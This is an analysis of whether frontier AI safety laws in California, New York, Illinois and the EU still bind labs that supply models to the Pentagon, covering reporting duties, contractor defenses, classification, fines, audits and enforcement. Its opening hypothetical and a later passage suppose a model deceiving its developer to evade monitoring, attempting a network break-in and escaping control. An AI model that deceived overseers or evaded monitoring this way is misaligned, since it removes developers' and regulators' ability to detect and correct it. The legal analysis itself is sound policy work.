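Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that the California, New York and Illinois laws share most of their definitions. All three would normally require a report. They cover a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. If the model had tried the same break-in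 without deceiving its developer, and nobody had been hurt, the lab might have had nothing to report.

### Military use under the EU AI Act

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion covers systems from both weapons makers and labs, whether or not the buyer has modified them.

Most of the difficulty comes from the word "exclusively", and recital 24 of the Act explains how to treat mixed cases. A company that sells a system for both military and civilian purposes must comply with the Act. If an army uses a civilian product to plan operations, the Act does not cover that use, but the seller's duties for the civilian product continue. If a police force borrows a military system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies, and the police must ensure that the system complies.

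A lab therefore can't use the exemption for a model that it also sells to the public. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The lab in the example used over ten times as many, so it has to evaluate the public version, reduce systemic risks, including those from development, and report serious incidents. The classified version is outside the Act mainly because the lab never sells it in Europe. The exemption would matter if the lab sold that version to the French armed forces, for example.

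The EU AI Act's military exemption may not cover AI models. Article 2(3), which contains the exemption, mentions only AI systems, whereas the Act's research exemptions mention both systems and models. This matters because the heaviest duties on frontier labs apply to providers of models. A lab that supplied a model alone to European militaries would have to argue that the exemption covers models too. It would have a good case, because the same paragraph leaves national security to the member states, regardless of who carries out the work for them.

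The lab would not have to report the training incident to the European authorities, even if it did no defense work. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and this incident had no such result.

### Federal contracts in the state laws

SB 1047, California's first attempt to regulate frontier models, was stricter than the present law, and the governor vetoed it in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Under the bill's text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the main safety duties would not have applied to products or services where they would "strictly conflict" with the terms of a federal contract. The duties would still have applied to every use outside such a contract, even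 if a federal agency had already developed, trained or used the same model.

SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, has only half of this arrangement. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a frontier developer and a federal body, but no clause preserves the developer's duties for other uses of the same model. The exception is also wider than SB 1047's because it covers the entire act, including whistleblower protections.

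The missing provision could matter for shared training. A standard Pentagon contract clause forbids a contractor to release even unclassified information about the contract, or any related program, without written approval. The labs' prototype agreements need not include it, but the parties could add something similar. If the lab in the example had accepted such a term, and the Pentagon regarded the base model as part of a related program, the lab would need permission to tell California about the incident. SB 53 requires a report within 15 days of discovery. If the Pentagon refused, the lab could argue that its contract strictly conflicted with its duty to report, and California might learn nothing about an incident in the training of a model that millions of its residents use.

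A court could easily reject this argument. The lab built the base model with its own money, so a judge might find that the contract did not cover it. The required report also needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use, so the lab could probably write one without mentioning the Pentagon. Courts must also interpret SB 53 liberally in favor of its purposes, and a contract that allows disclosure with permission does not clearly conflict with the law until the Pentagon has refused permission. But the act doesn't define a strict conflict, and the lab and the Pentagon would write the contract with no duty to consider California's interests.

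The other two states, New York and Illinois, did not copy the exception for federal contracts. New York's amended RAISE Act exempts Empire AI, a state-backed research consortium, and universities engaged in academic research, but has no exception for federal contracts (New York State Senate, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect in January 2027. Its duties apply in addition to those under other laws, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026). The main provisions of Illinois's SB 315 also lack an exception for federal contracts, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Both states would require a report within 72 hours.

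Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the California, New York and Illinois laws each cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in that state, so a lab based in California cannot avoid the other two by its location. A lab that wanted to withhold a report because of a Pentagon contract could cite California's own statute there, but in New York or Illinois it would have to persuade a court that federal law overrides the state's rule.

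All three laws exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from the definition of catastrophic risk. If the military lawfully used the classified version to shut down an enemy's power grid, the lab would not have to treat that damage as a catastrophic risk. But training the base model was the lab's own activity, so the exclusion does not cover it.

The exclusion is also limited, because the laws separately require a report when loss of control of a frontier model causes death or injury, whether or not the incident meets the definition of catastrophic risk. If a military model escaped control and hurt someone, the incident would apparently be reportable even during a lawful operation. But the lab might not find out, since Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

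Federal reporting rules could create a more orderly exemption. California, New York and Illinois all allow a lab to meet its duty to report incidents by following a federal standard that the state has accepted as equivalent or stricter. A future rule for the Pentagon's AI suppliers might qualify. In California, the lab could then report to federal officials alone. New York would still require a copy of each report, and Illinois would accept a federal standard only if it also required equivalent independent audits. Any loss to California would depend on whether federal officials acted on the reports.

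### The government-contractor defense

In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia, and its copilot, David Boyle, drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing among other things that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outward and the water pressure held it shut. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that a military contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect if it can prove three things:

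- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The contractor warned the government about any dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The defense exists to keep courts from second-guessing a design that the government deliberately chose. The Court contrasted this with an official who orders ordinary helicopters by model number. If their hatches happen to open outward, the government has made no real decision about the hatch, and the manufacturer has no defense.

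Most sales of AI models resemble that order of ordinary helicopters. Suppose the lab did not fully correct its model, and months later the public version broke into a hospital's network and a patient died. If the patient's family sued, the defense would not help the lab, because the Pentagon had approved nothing about that version.

If the classified version did the same thing, the lab would have to show that the Pentagon had approved precise specifications for whatever caused the harm. That is difficult when the cause lies in the base training, because nobody can yet specify a model's behavior as precisely as an engineer can draw a hatch for an official to approve. The lab would have a stronger case if the harm had resulted from a particular change the Pentagon insisted on, such as removing the model's refusal to attack civilian networks.

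The duty to warn affects the lab long before any lawsuit, because concealing the training incident from the Pentagon may cost it the legal defense later. The rule therefore gives the lab a reason to be candid with the Pentagon, but no reason to be candid with the public.

*Boyle* also concerned compensation for a death. Reporting an incident to New York does not require a lab to change any design that the Pentagon chose, so a court would have little reason to extend the defense to that duty. The three state laws rely on civil penalties, which only the attorney general can seek for late reports and similar violations. The defense therefore largely does not apply to these laws and matters more for private lawsuits.

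### State regulation of federal contractors

Under the doctrine of intergovernmental immunity, a state may not regulate the federal government directly or discriminate against it or its contractors. The Supreme Court applied the ban on discrimination in *United States v. Washington* (2022). Washington State had made it easier for workers at Hanford, a former nuclear weapons site, to get compensation for illness. The law covered only people who worked there for the federal government, mostly through contractors. The Court unanimously struck it down because it burdened the federal government and its contractors but not others.

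The three state AI laws apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, whether or not they sell to the military. The laws' heavier duties apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Crowell & Moring cites a projection that the number of models above the computing threshold will grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A law that covers more companies is harder to portray as an attack on federal contractors.

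New York's exemption for Empire AI gives a lab a slightly better argument. The Supreme Court struck down a Texas tax that treated companies leasing federal land worse than those leasing state land. A lab could argue that New York similarly regulates a federal supplier but exempts a consortium the state supports. The state would answer that the consortium serves academic research and that the act treats a commercial lab with a Pentagon contract the same as one with no federal work, which seems a strong enough answer.

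A lab could instead argue that a state was controlling the federal government's work. In *Leslie Miller v. Arkansas* (1956), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a contractor that had started building at an Air Force base without a state license. Federal officials had already judged the contractor fit for the job, and Arkansas could not require a second judgment. In 2022, a federal appeals court ruled against California's ban on private detention centers because the ban would have prevented the federal government from using contractors to hold immigrants.

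New York and Illinois have one rule that looks a little like a license. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. A lab could object to this requirement for work it does solely for the Pentagon, but the rule's resemblance to the Arkansas license is weak. The required disclosures are mostly facts such as the company's name, offices and owners, and neither law makes filing depend on a judgment that the lab is competent.

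The objection would be much stronger against a state rule that delayed delivery of the classified version until a state official judged it safe, but none of the three laws has such a rule. The objection also wouldn't excuse the lab from reporting the training incident, because a report after the event doesn't limit what the military may buy or how it may use what it buys.

### Government payment for dangerous work

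Public Law 85-804, which Congress passed in 1958, lets the government make unusual contract promises when they would help national defense. It can promise to pay a contractor's losses from work that is "unusually hazardous or nuclear". The Army promised this to the maker of its anthrax vaccine in 1998.

A senior official must approve the government's promise to cover losses, and the contract must define the risk. Under the standard clause, the government covers outsiders' claims for death, injury or property damage, and some of the contractor's own losses, to the extent that insurance does not. The government does not pay if the contractor's leaders caused the loss through willful misconduct or bad faith.

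Contractors can't assume that the government will cover claims against them unless it has promised to do so. The makers of Agent Orange, a herbicide that the military used in Vietnam, settled veterans' claims for $180 million. Two of them then sought reimbursement from the government for their shares, but in *Hercules v. United States* (1996) the Supreme Court found no contractual promise to reimburse them.

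A frontier lab might meet the test, since the law doesn't restrict the protection to particular technologies and an agent that can break into networks may be hard to insure. But to get the protection, the lab would have to tell the government that its product was unusually hazardous, and a regulator or an injured person's lawyer could use that statement against the lab.

In the example, a promise to cover cyberattacks by the classified version could result in taxpayers compensating the hospital patient's family. A promise limited to military use would not cover the same accident if the public version caused it. If the parties defined the risk as any defect from base training, the promise might cover both versions, but officials would have little reason to insure the lab's commercial business.

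This protection leaves all of the lab's safety duties in place. The lab must still report the incident, and the protection does not cover a state penalty for failing to do so, because the penalty is not a claim for death, injury or property damage. But a company that expects the government to pay for an accident has less reason to spend its own money on preventing one. The exclusion for willful misconduct preserves some of that incentive, though ordinary carelessness might cost the lab little.

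### Classified information

Secrecy could make a duty hard to enforce even if no exemption applies. A lab employee who sends classified information to state officials who aren't authorized to receive it could go to prison, and no state law can permit the disclosure.

The lab can't declare its own work secret, though. The executive order on classification allows information to be classified only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. It also forbids officials to classify information to conceal a violation of the law or avoid embarrassment. The lab trained the base model with its own money for its own products, so the logs of the incident would normally remain unclassified. If the lab had used classified Pentagon data in the base training, the logs could be classified. But it might then be unable to sell the public version, so it has a strong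 commercial reason to keep classified data out of the shared training.

Much more becomes secret once the lab starts training the classified version. But delivering that version to the Pentagon still appears to count as deploying a frontier model, because the state laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party. If so, California and Illinois would require a public report on the model's intended uses and risk assessments. New York would require one only if someone developed, deployed or operated that version at least partly in the state.

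All three states let a lab redact information to protect national security or comply with federal law. The lab must describe and justify the redactions as far as security permits, and keep the original for five years. Redaction probably makes publication possible, but the published version could be a page or two of generalities. The lab also makes the initial decision about what to remove. Any lab can redact on these grounds, but a defense supplier can claim them more plausibly.

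Incident reports go to state officials instead of the public, and the states exempt them from public records requests. The officials may still lack security clearances, but the lab could send them an unclassified account of the incident that leaves out any military details. For the incident in shared training, that account could be nearly complete.

Illinois's annual audit is harder to reconcile with classified work. From 2028, large developers must give an independent auditor the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The lab may require the auditor to work on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. These precautions protect trade secrets well, but to see classified files the auditor would also need a clearance, and the government would have to agree that the audit justified access. The Pentagon could therefore decide how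 much of the classified version an Illinois auditor saw, without invoking any exemption in Illinois law.

State officials would have even less access than the auditor. Illinois gives its attorney general and emergency management agency the audit report with redactions, including those for national security. If the auditor found a serious defect in the classified version, the officials who enforce the law might learn only that part of the report was redacted.

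If a dispute reached court, the federal government could invoke the state-secrets privilege to keep evidence out. The Supreme Court accepted the privilege in the leading case, *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), after the widows of three civilians killed in a bomber crash asked for the Air Force's accident report. The head of the department must formally claim the privilege after personally considering the matter, and a judge must find a reasonable danger that disclosure would harm national security. The crash report, which became public decades later, described maintenance failures and contained little about the secret equipment on board.

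Only the government can claim the privilege, so a lab on bad terms with the Pentagon could not count on it. A successful claim usually removes the secret evidence and the case continues, but a judge may dismiss a case that cannot be tried fairly without that evidence. New York could probably use ordinary company records to prove that the lab's report about the shared training was late. A lawsuit over an accident on a military network would be much more vulnerable to a claim of privilege.

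### Which duties survive

| Duty or liability | Base model and public version | Classified version |
|---|---|---|
| Report the training incident to New York and Illinois | Survives, within 72 hours | The same report covers the shared training; classified details stay out |
| Report it to California | Survives, within 15 days, unless the report strictly conflicts with a federal contract | Same, with more chance of a conflict over later military training |
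| Publish a report on release | Survives in all three states | Probably survives in California and Illinois, with heavy redactions; in New York only with a link to the state |
| Undergo an audit in Illinois | Survives | Depends on the Pentagon's giving the auditor access |
| Manage systemic risk under the EU AI Act | Survives | Does not apply |
| Compensate people the model harms | The lab remains liable | The lab may have a defense, or the government may pay |

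Most of the exemptions are in the right-hand column. In the other column, only California's contract clause could weaken a reporting duty. A lab that builds its defense and public models from the same base is still mostly covered by the law, because the state rules and the EU's duties apply to the public version regardless of what else the lab makes from that base.

### Company, product or use

None of the six routes exempts a company as such. The EU exemption depends on how people use a system. The *Boyle* defense applies to a particular design, and indemnification covers the risk defined in a contract. Intergovernmental immunity protects the federal government's operations, while secrecy protects information. California's clause is the hardest to limit because it depends on contract terms, which could cover a single military product or the base model underlying all of a lab's products.

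An exemption for military use would protect Lockheed more than a frontier lab. Nearly everything about an F-35 is military, so the exemption would cover the whole aircraft. Anthropic earns less than 1 percent of its revenue from government contracts, so an exemption for that work would leave almost all of its business under the ordinary rules. Premise 4 of the protection argument is that the labs' protection will extend to safety rules. In law, it extends to the military versions of their models but only slightly to the models that the public uses.

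A lab could gain more by training a separate model exclusively for the military, with government money and classified data. Secrecy would then cover the training as well as the finished model, and the lab could claim the EU exemption more easily. If the Pentagon trained the model itself, with help from a lab's engineers, New York and Illinois would struggle to apply their laws to the model, because both define a developer as a nongovernmental person or organization. But the lab could no longer spread the cost of one base model across all its customers, and its public models would still be regulated as before.

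The opposite danger is that military terms come to cover the shared model. A broad promise of confidentiality could cause this without the California government's agreement, and the public might not learn of the promise until the lab cited it. California could prevent most of this by restoring the SB 1047 provision that kept the safety duties in force for every use outside a federal contract. The lab would still have to report what happened in the training of its public model, but it would not have to disclose the Pentagon's secrets.

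## Enforcing safety rules against a lab the government needs

Most of a lab's business stays under the ordinary safety rules even if the military buys a version of its model, but officials still have to enforce those rules. If defense work even partly protects labs from regulation, officials will hesitate to impose any penalty that interrupts military supply. They therefore need penalties that hurt the lab without stopping its deliveries to the military.

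### Sanctions and military supply

| Sanction | Effect on military supply | Who could impose it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | None, unless it cripples the lab | Courts, in suits by state attorneys general; the European Commission |
| Court-appointed monitor | None | A judge, usually as part of a plea or settlement |
| Liability of executives | Little, since the company keeps operating | Courts, in cases under general laws such as those on fraud |
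| Limit on civilian release | None, if military deliveries continue | The European Commission, within the EU |
| Exclusion from contracts | Supply ends, at once or after a transition | Federal agencies |

Exclusion is the least suitable of the five. A lab like Anthropic earns little from government contracts, so excluding it directly costs the company almost nothing, while the military loses a useful product.

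A monitor is an outsider who spends a few years checking whether a company keeps its promises to a court or to prosecutors. Volkswagen accepted one for three years after pleading guilty in 2017 to cheating on diesel emissions tests, and it kept making cars. A lab under a monitor could likewise keep delivering models. Getting a monitor appointed is harder. Prosecutors gave up on requiring one for Boeing, and California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 don't provide for one, though a state attorney general could ask for one in a settlement.

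Executives can be liable for failures they did not personally cause. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over a rat-infested warehouse because he had the authority to correct the problem. His fine was only $250, but few executives want a criminal record. Congress could require a lab's chief executive to certify its incident reports, as chief executives of listed companies already certify their accounts. The three state laws penalize the developer, in practice the company, for safety violations. Sanctions on executives may be weakened if politicians consider an executive irreplaceable too, as Trump seems to have done with Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

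A limit on civilian release threatens the income a lab cares about most. Anthropic's annualized revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, reached $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). If a new model would bring in a tenth of that, a share chosen for illustration, each day's delay would cost the company about $22 million. Regulators could restrict only the public version and let the military version go ahead. That makes sense if they fear that criminals will use the model to build weapons, but not if they fear that the model will escape its developer's control, because running it on a military network does not make it safe.

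### The size of the fines

Fines interfere least with supply, but the maximum fines in the state laws are tiny for a leading lab. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. The Illinois and New York laws allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the Illinois General Assembly's text and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026). Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

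| Maximum penalty | Amount for Anthropic | Share of $81 billion in annualized revenue | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, each violation | $1 million | 0.0012% | 6.5 minutes |
| RAISE Act or SB 315, first violation | $1 million | 0.0012% | 6.5 minutes |
| RAISE Act or SB 315, later violation | $3 million | 0.0037% | 19 minutes |
| EU AI Act, decision in 2026 | $138 million | 0.17% | 15 hours |
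| EU AI Act, decision in 2027 | About $1.5 billion | About 1.9% | About a week |

The $81 billion is projected from a fast-growing company's latest sales. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts revenue for that quarter at $17 billion. Four such quarters would total $68 billion, which would raise each share in the table by about a fifth without changing anything important.

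The two EU figures differ because the maximum fine depends on the previous year's turnover. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was about $4.6 billion, according to Financial Express's *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. Its 2026 revenue will probably be around $50 billion, since it took in $33 billion in the first nine months. The maximum fine would grow about elevenfold at the start of 2027.

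A fixed cap has the opposite problem, because it matters less as a lab grows. One million dollars was 0.022 percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, about 18 times its share of the company's revenue now.

Legislators in California and New York had considered larger amounts. Amendments to California's SB 53 cut its maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York also cut its maximums by 90 percent in 2026 (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Even its original $30 million maximum for a repeat violation would have equaled about three hours of Anthropic's revenue. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have capped the penalty for a first violation at 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and the penalty for later violations at 30 percent (Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*). For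 a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, those maximums would have been $100 million and $300 million.

A fine deters a violation when

p × F > G

where p is the chance that the lab has to pay, F is the fine, and G is what the lab gains by breaking the rule. Suppose that hiding an embarrassing incident saves a lab $50 million in sales, and that regulators would discover it half the time. The fine would have to exceed $100 million. None of the state penalties comes close, but the EU maximum for 2027 would be 15 times the required amount. Regulators seldom impose the maximum, so this comparison flatters the EU law somewhat.

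State fines can still enforce routine compliance, because a lab gains almost nothing by withholding a harmless document. They are weakest when a report would seriously damage the lab, which is also when officials most need it. The federal penalty proposed in the FRONTIER Act is closer to the right size. Its maximum of $10 million per day would take 4.5 percent of Anthropic's revenue for as long as a violation lasted.

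Bad publicity might deter a listed company more than the fine. Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion in November, so a 1 percent fall in its shares would cost its owners about $15 billion. But shares don't always fall on bad news. Boeing's rose slightly after it agreed to plead guilty.

### Keeping several suppliers ready

If the Pentagon wants to be able to exclude a lab, it has to shorten the time needed to replace that lab, which was the quantity that mattered most in the earlier inequality on disruption. Besides signing contracts with several labs, the Pentagon would have to keep a second model approved and ready to use, and retest it whenever its developer released a new version.

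Anthropic's exclusion shows how uncertain replacing a lab can be without that preparation. Toh and Mullins wrote in October 2026 that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate substitute for Claude. They cited reports, some from March, that the military was relying more on OpenAI's models but struggling to remove Claude from critical systems. In November, the Pentagon's Emil Michael said Claude was no longer used for war activities.

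Congress may make it easier for the Pentagon to replace some contractors. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, reports that the House and Senate drafts of the defense bill both make "government purpose rights" the default in contracts. These rights generally let the government share a contractor's technical data or software with another company that does government work. This could help the Pentagon replace the company that maintains a targeting platform. It would probably help less with a frontier model, which the lab trains with its own money and rents out. The Senate draft also doesn't say how the rights would apply to commercial suppliers.

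Having more suppliers can also weaken safety, because it strengthens the government in any dispute with a lab, including one in which the government wants fewer safeguards. The Pentagon could drop Anthropic over its two restrictions partly because OpenAI was ready to replace it.

### Separating the buyer from the regulator

Until 1975, one federal agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, made nuclear weapons, promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress created the commission in 1946 to take over the wartime bomb program, and in 1954 added the tasks of encouraging and licensing private reactors. In hearings that began in 1972, some of the commission's own experts questioned its standards for emergency cooling systems, and critics accused it of playing down their doubts.

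Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission through the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and inspection, and a separate agency, later part of the Department of Energy, took over research, the promotion of nuclear power and the weapons plants. The regulator that could order a reactor to close was no longer responsible for the industry's growth.

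The commission that investigated the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island found that the old promotional philosophy still influenced the regulators after the division. Many of them had come from the former agency. Supporters of nuclear power have made the opposite complaint, that a regulator with no stake in new reactors has little reason to approve them.

The weapons plants are the more worrying part of the precedent for AI, because the new regulator had no general authority over them. At Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium parts for bombs, the Department of Energy was both the customer and the main nuclear safety overseer. The FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency, neither of which needed the plant's output, finally raided it in 1989. Its operator, Rockwell, pleaded guilty to environmental crimes in 1992 and paid $18.5 million. Copying the 1974 division for AI would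 improve oversight of public models, but military versions could remain under the Pentagon's oversight unless Congress gave an outside regulator authority over them too.

The states already separate AI safety oversight from military work. In California, incident reports go to the state's emergency services office. In Illinois, they go to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that a new office in the state's financial regulator can write rules for frontier developers. None of these offices runs a military network. The Commerce Department, where the FRONTIER Act would put its AI security official, is less detached because it also promotes American exports.

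Even a separate federal agency may not be independent of the president, who also commands the Pentagon. In June 2025, Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, before Hanson's term ended.

### Auditors with security clearances

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of large frontier developers, and California and New York have no equivalent, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). From 2028, each developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not tie the auditor's pay to the result. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of it.

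The auditor checks whether the lab complied with the law's requirements for safety frameworks and disclosure, including whether it followed its own framework. The law does not require the auditor to decide whether the model is safe. A lab with a vague framework could therefore pass more easily than one with demanding commitments. The lab also chooses the auditor, and an auditor who wants next year's work has a reason to be lenient even though the fee is fixed.

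Auditors of classified models would also need security clearances. Since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), courts have been very reluctant to question federal officials' decisions about who gets one. If a lab and the Pentagon both disliked an auditor, the Pentagon could deny that auditor a clearance with little explanation.

Congress could reduce this problem by assigning the classified part of the audits to the Government Accountability Office, its own audit agency, which already has staff with clearances. Private auditors could still examine the shared base model and the public version. The executive branch might resist giving Congress's auditors full access, but Congress controls its budget. The audits would be slow to start because few people understand both frontier models and classified systems.

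### Technical capacity inside government

Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its ability to develop, maintain and oversee important parts of its AI infrastructure, especially data systems, which supply the information that models learn from and turn into battlefield intelligence. If the government controlled those systems, it could connect a different lab's model without first recovering its own data from a vendor's platform.

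Toh and Mullins trace the present arrangement to Project Maven, a Pentagon program that began in 2017 to use AI for targeting and other intelligence. Google withdrew the following year after thousands of its employees protested, and Palantir took over its work. The public argued about automating warfare, but Toh and Mullins think it paid too little attention to whether the military should have outsourced this work at all.

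Cost is the obvious difficulty with a government lab. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' account of its prospectus, and the lab would also have to compete to hire engineers. Toh and Mullins accept that the government would face inefficiencies and upfront costs. They do not propose a complete break from commercial technology, and their narrower plan is more realistic than building a public rival to Claude.

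If a lab claims that a safety measure would delay military deliveries by a year, officials may have to accept the claim unless government experts can test it. But if all those experts work for the Pentagon, they will mostly answer the Pentagon's questions, so a regulator would need its own experts.

### Safety terms in procurement contracts

The government could also put safety requirements in its contracts, which is much faster than passing a law. Hegseth needed only a memorandum to impose his "any lawful use" clause. A later defense secretary could require incident reports and outside tests the same way, whereas Illinois's audits do not begin until 2028.

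As a buyer, the Pentagon can inspect things that a state official may never see. It can make access to records a condition of payment, test a model before accepting it, and refuse a version that fails. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly lies to get paid may also owe three times the government's loss. If a court treated a full $200 million agreement as the loss, a lab could owe $600 million, far more than any single state safety fine. Whistleblowers can bring these cases for the government and receive part of the money recovered, although the Justice Department can ask a court to dismiss them.

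Castro (2026), in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, argues that contractors in aerospace and cybersecurity routinely set safety standards and limits on how customers operate their products. He sees safeguards built into a model as a useful backstop to the military's own controls. But he argues that if contract pressure can remove a safeguard, people will treat it as negotiable, so the basic limits belong in law. Otherwise, companies may weaken their safeguards to stay eligible for contracts, or leave the market if they refuse.

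Castro is writing about military uses, but his objection is even stronger for rules that protect the public. The people at risk from a model are not parties to the contract and usually cannot enforce it. They may not even know its terms, since The Intercept had to sue to obtain the labs' 2025 agreements. The Pentagon and the lab can also agree to change a safety term at any time, and the Pentagon may waive one if it is in a hurry.

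Safety terms in a contract may also cover only the version the Pentagon buys, and they don't bind a lab without a federal contract. Threatening to end a contract puts little pressure on a company that earns almost all its money elsewhere. Safety terms are therefore a useful addition to law but a poor replacement for it. Congress could fix one of these defects, the Pentagon's ability to waive terms, by requiring certain terms by statute. The Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers is a step in that direction.

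### Who could act if the federal executive held back

State attorneys general have the clearest authority to enforce safety rules, but if one declines to sue over a late incident report, nobody else can collect that state's penalty. They can also sue under broader laws, where total penalties can be much higher. California's consumer protection law allows up to $2,500 per violation, and courts may count violations by the number of misleading communications. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh. A lab that misled millions of users about safety could face a similar case, because SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws in place.

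Private plaintiffs have less power over the safety rules themselves. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the Illinois and New York acts expressly rule out private suits over violations, while California's has no comparable statement. California does let safety employees sue over retaliation. Once an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to the punishment, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway, according to the text published by AGORA. A court order protecting the employee stays in force during an appeal.

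Lawsuits over actual harm can cost far more than state fines. Anthropic's 2025 accounts include $1.5 billion for settling *Bartz*, a suit by authors over its use of pirated books. That was about a third of its revenue for the year and 1,500 times SB 53's maximum fine for one violation. But copyright law sets damages for each infringed work, which makes large claims easier to calculate than most AI safety claims.

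Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may face liabilities its insurance does not cover (Franzen 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*) and that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe (Dina 2026, *Anthropic IPO*). A lab without insurance has more reason to prevent accidents because it would have to pay damages itself, at least up to the value of its assets. But victims can usually sue for damages only after they are harmed, and the damages from a disaster could exceed any company's assets.

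Courts can order a lab to pay, disclose evidence or stop a practice without the president's approval, but only if someone brings a case. The judge in Boeing's prosecution thought the government's deal with the company was inadequate but still had to let prosecutors drop the charge. A state or private plaintiff with its own claim can proceed without federal prosecutors.

The European Commission has the strongest formal powers, and it has no American weapons program to protect. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers that breach the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. It can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market.

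The US government can still put pressure on the European Commission. In September 2025, about two months after Google signed its Pentagon agreement, the Commission fined the company €2.95 billion over its advertising business, and Trump responded by threatening a trade investigation. That was an antitrust case, but it shows that the Commission will impose a large fine on a company that supplies the US military. European governments also depend on American weapons and intelligence, and a president who considered a lab vital could use that dependence in a dispute over AI safety.
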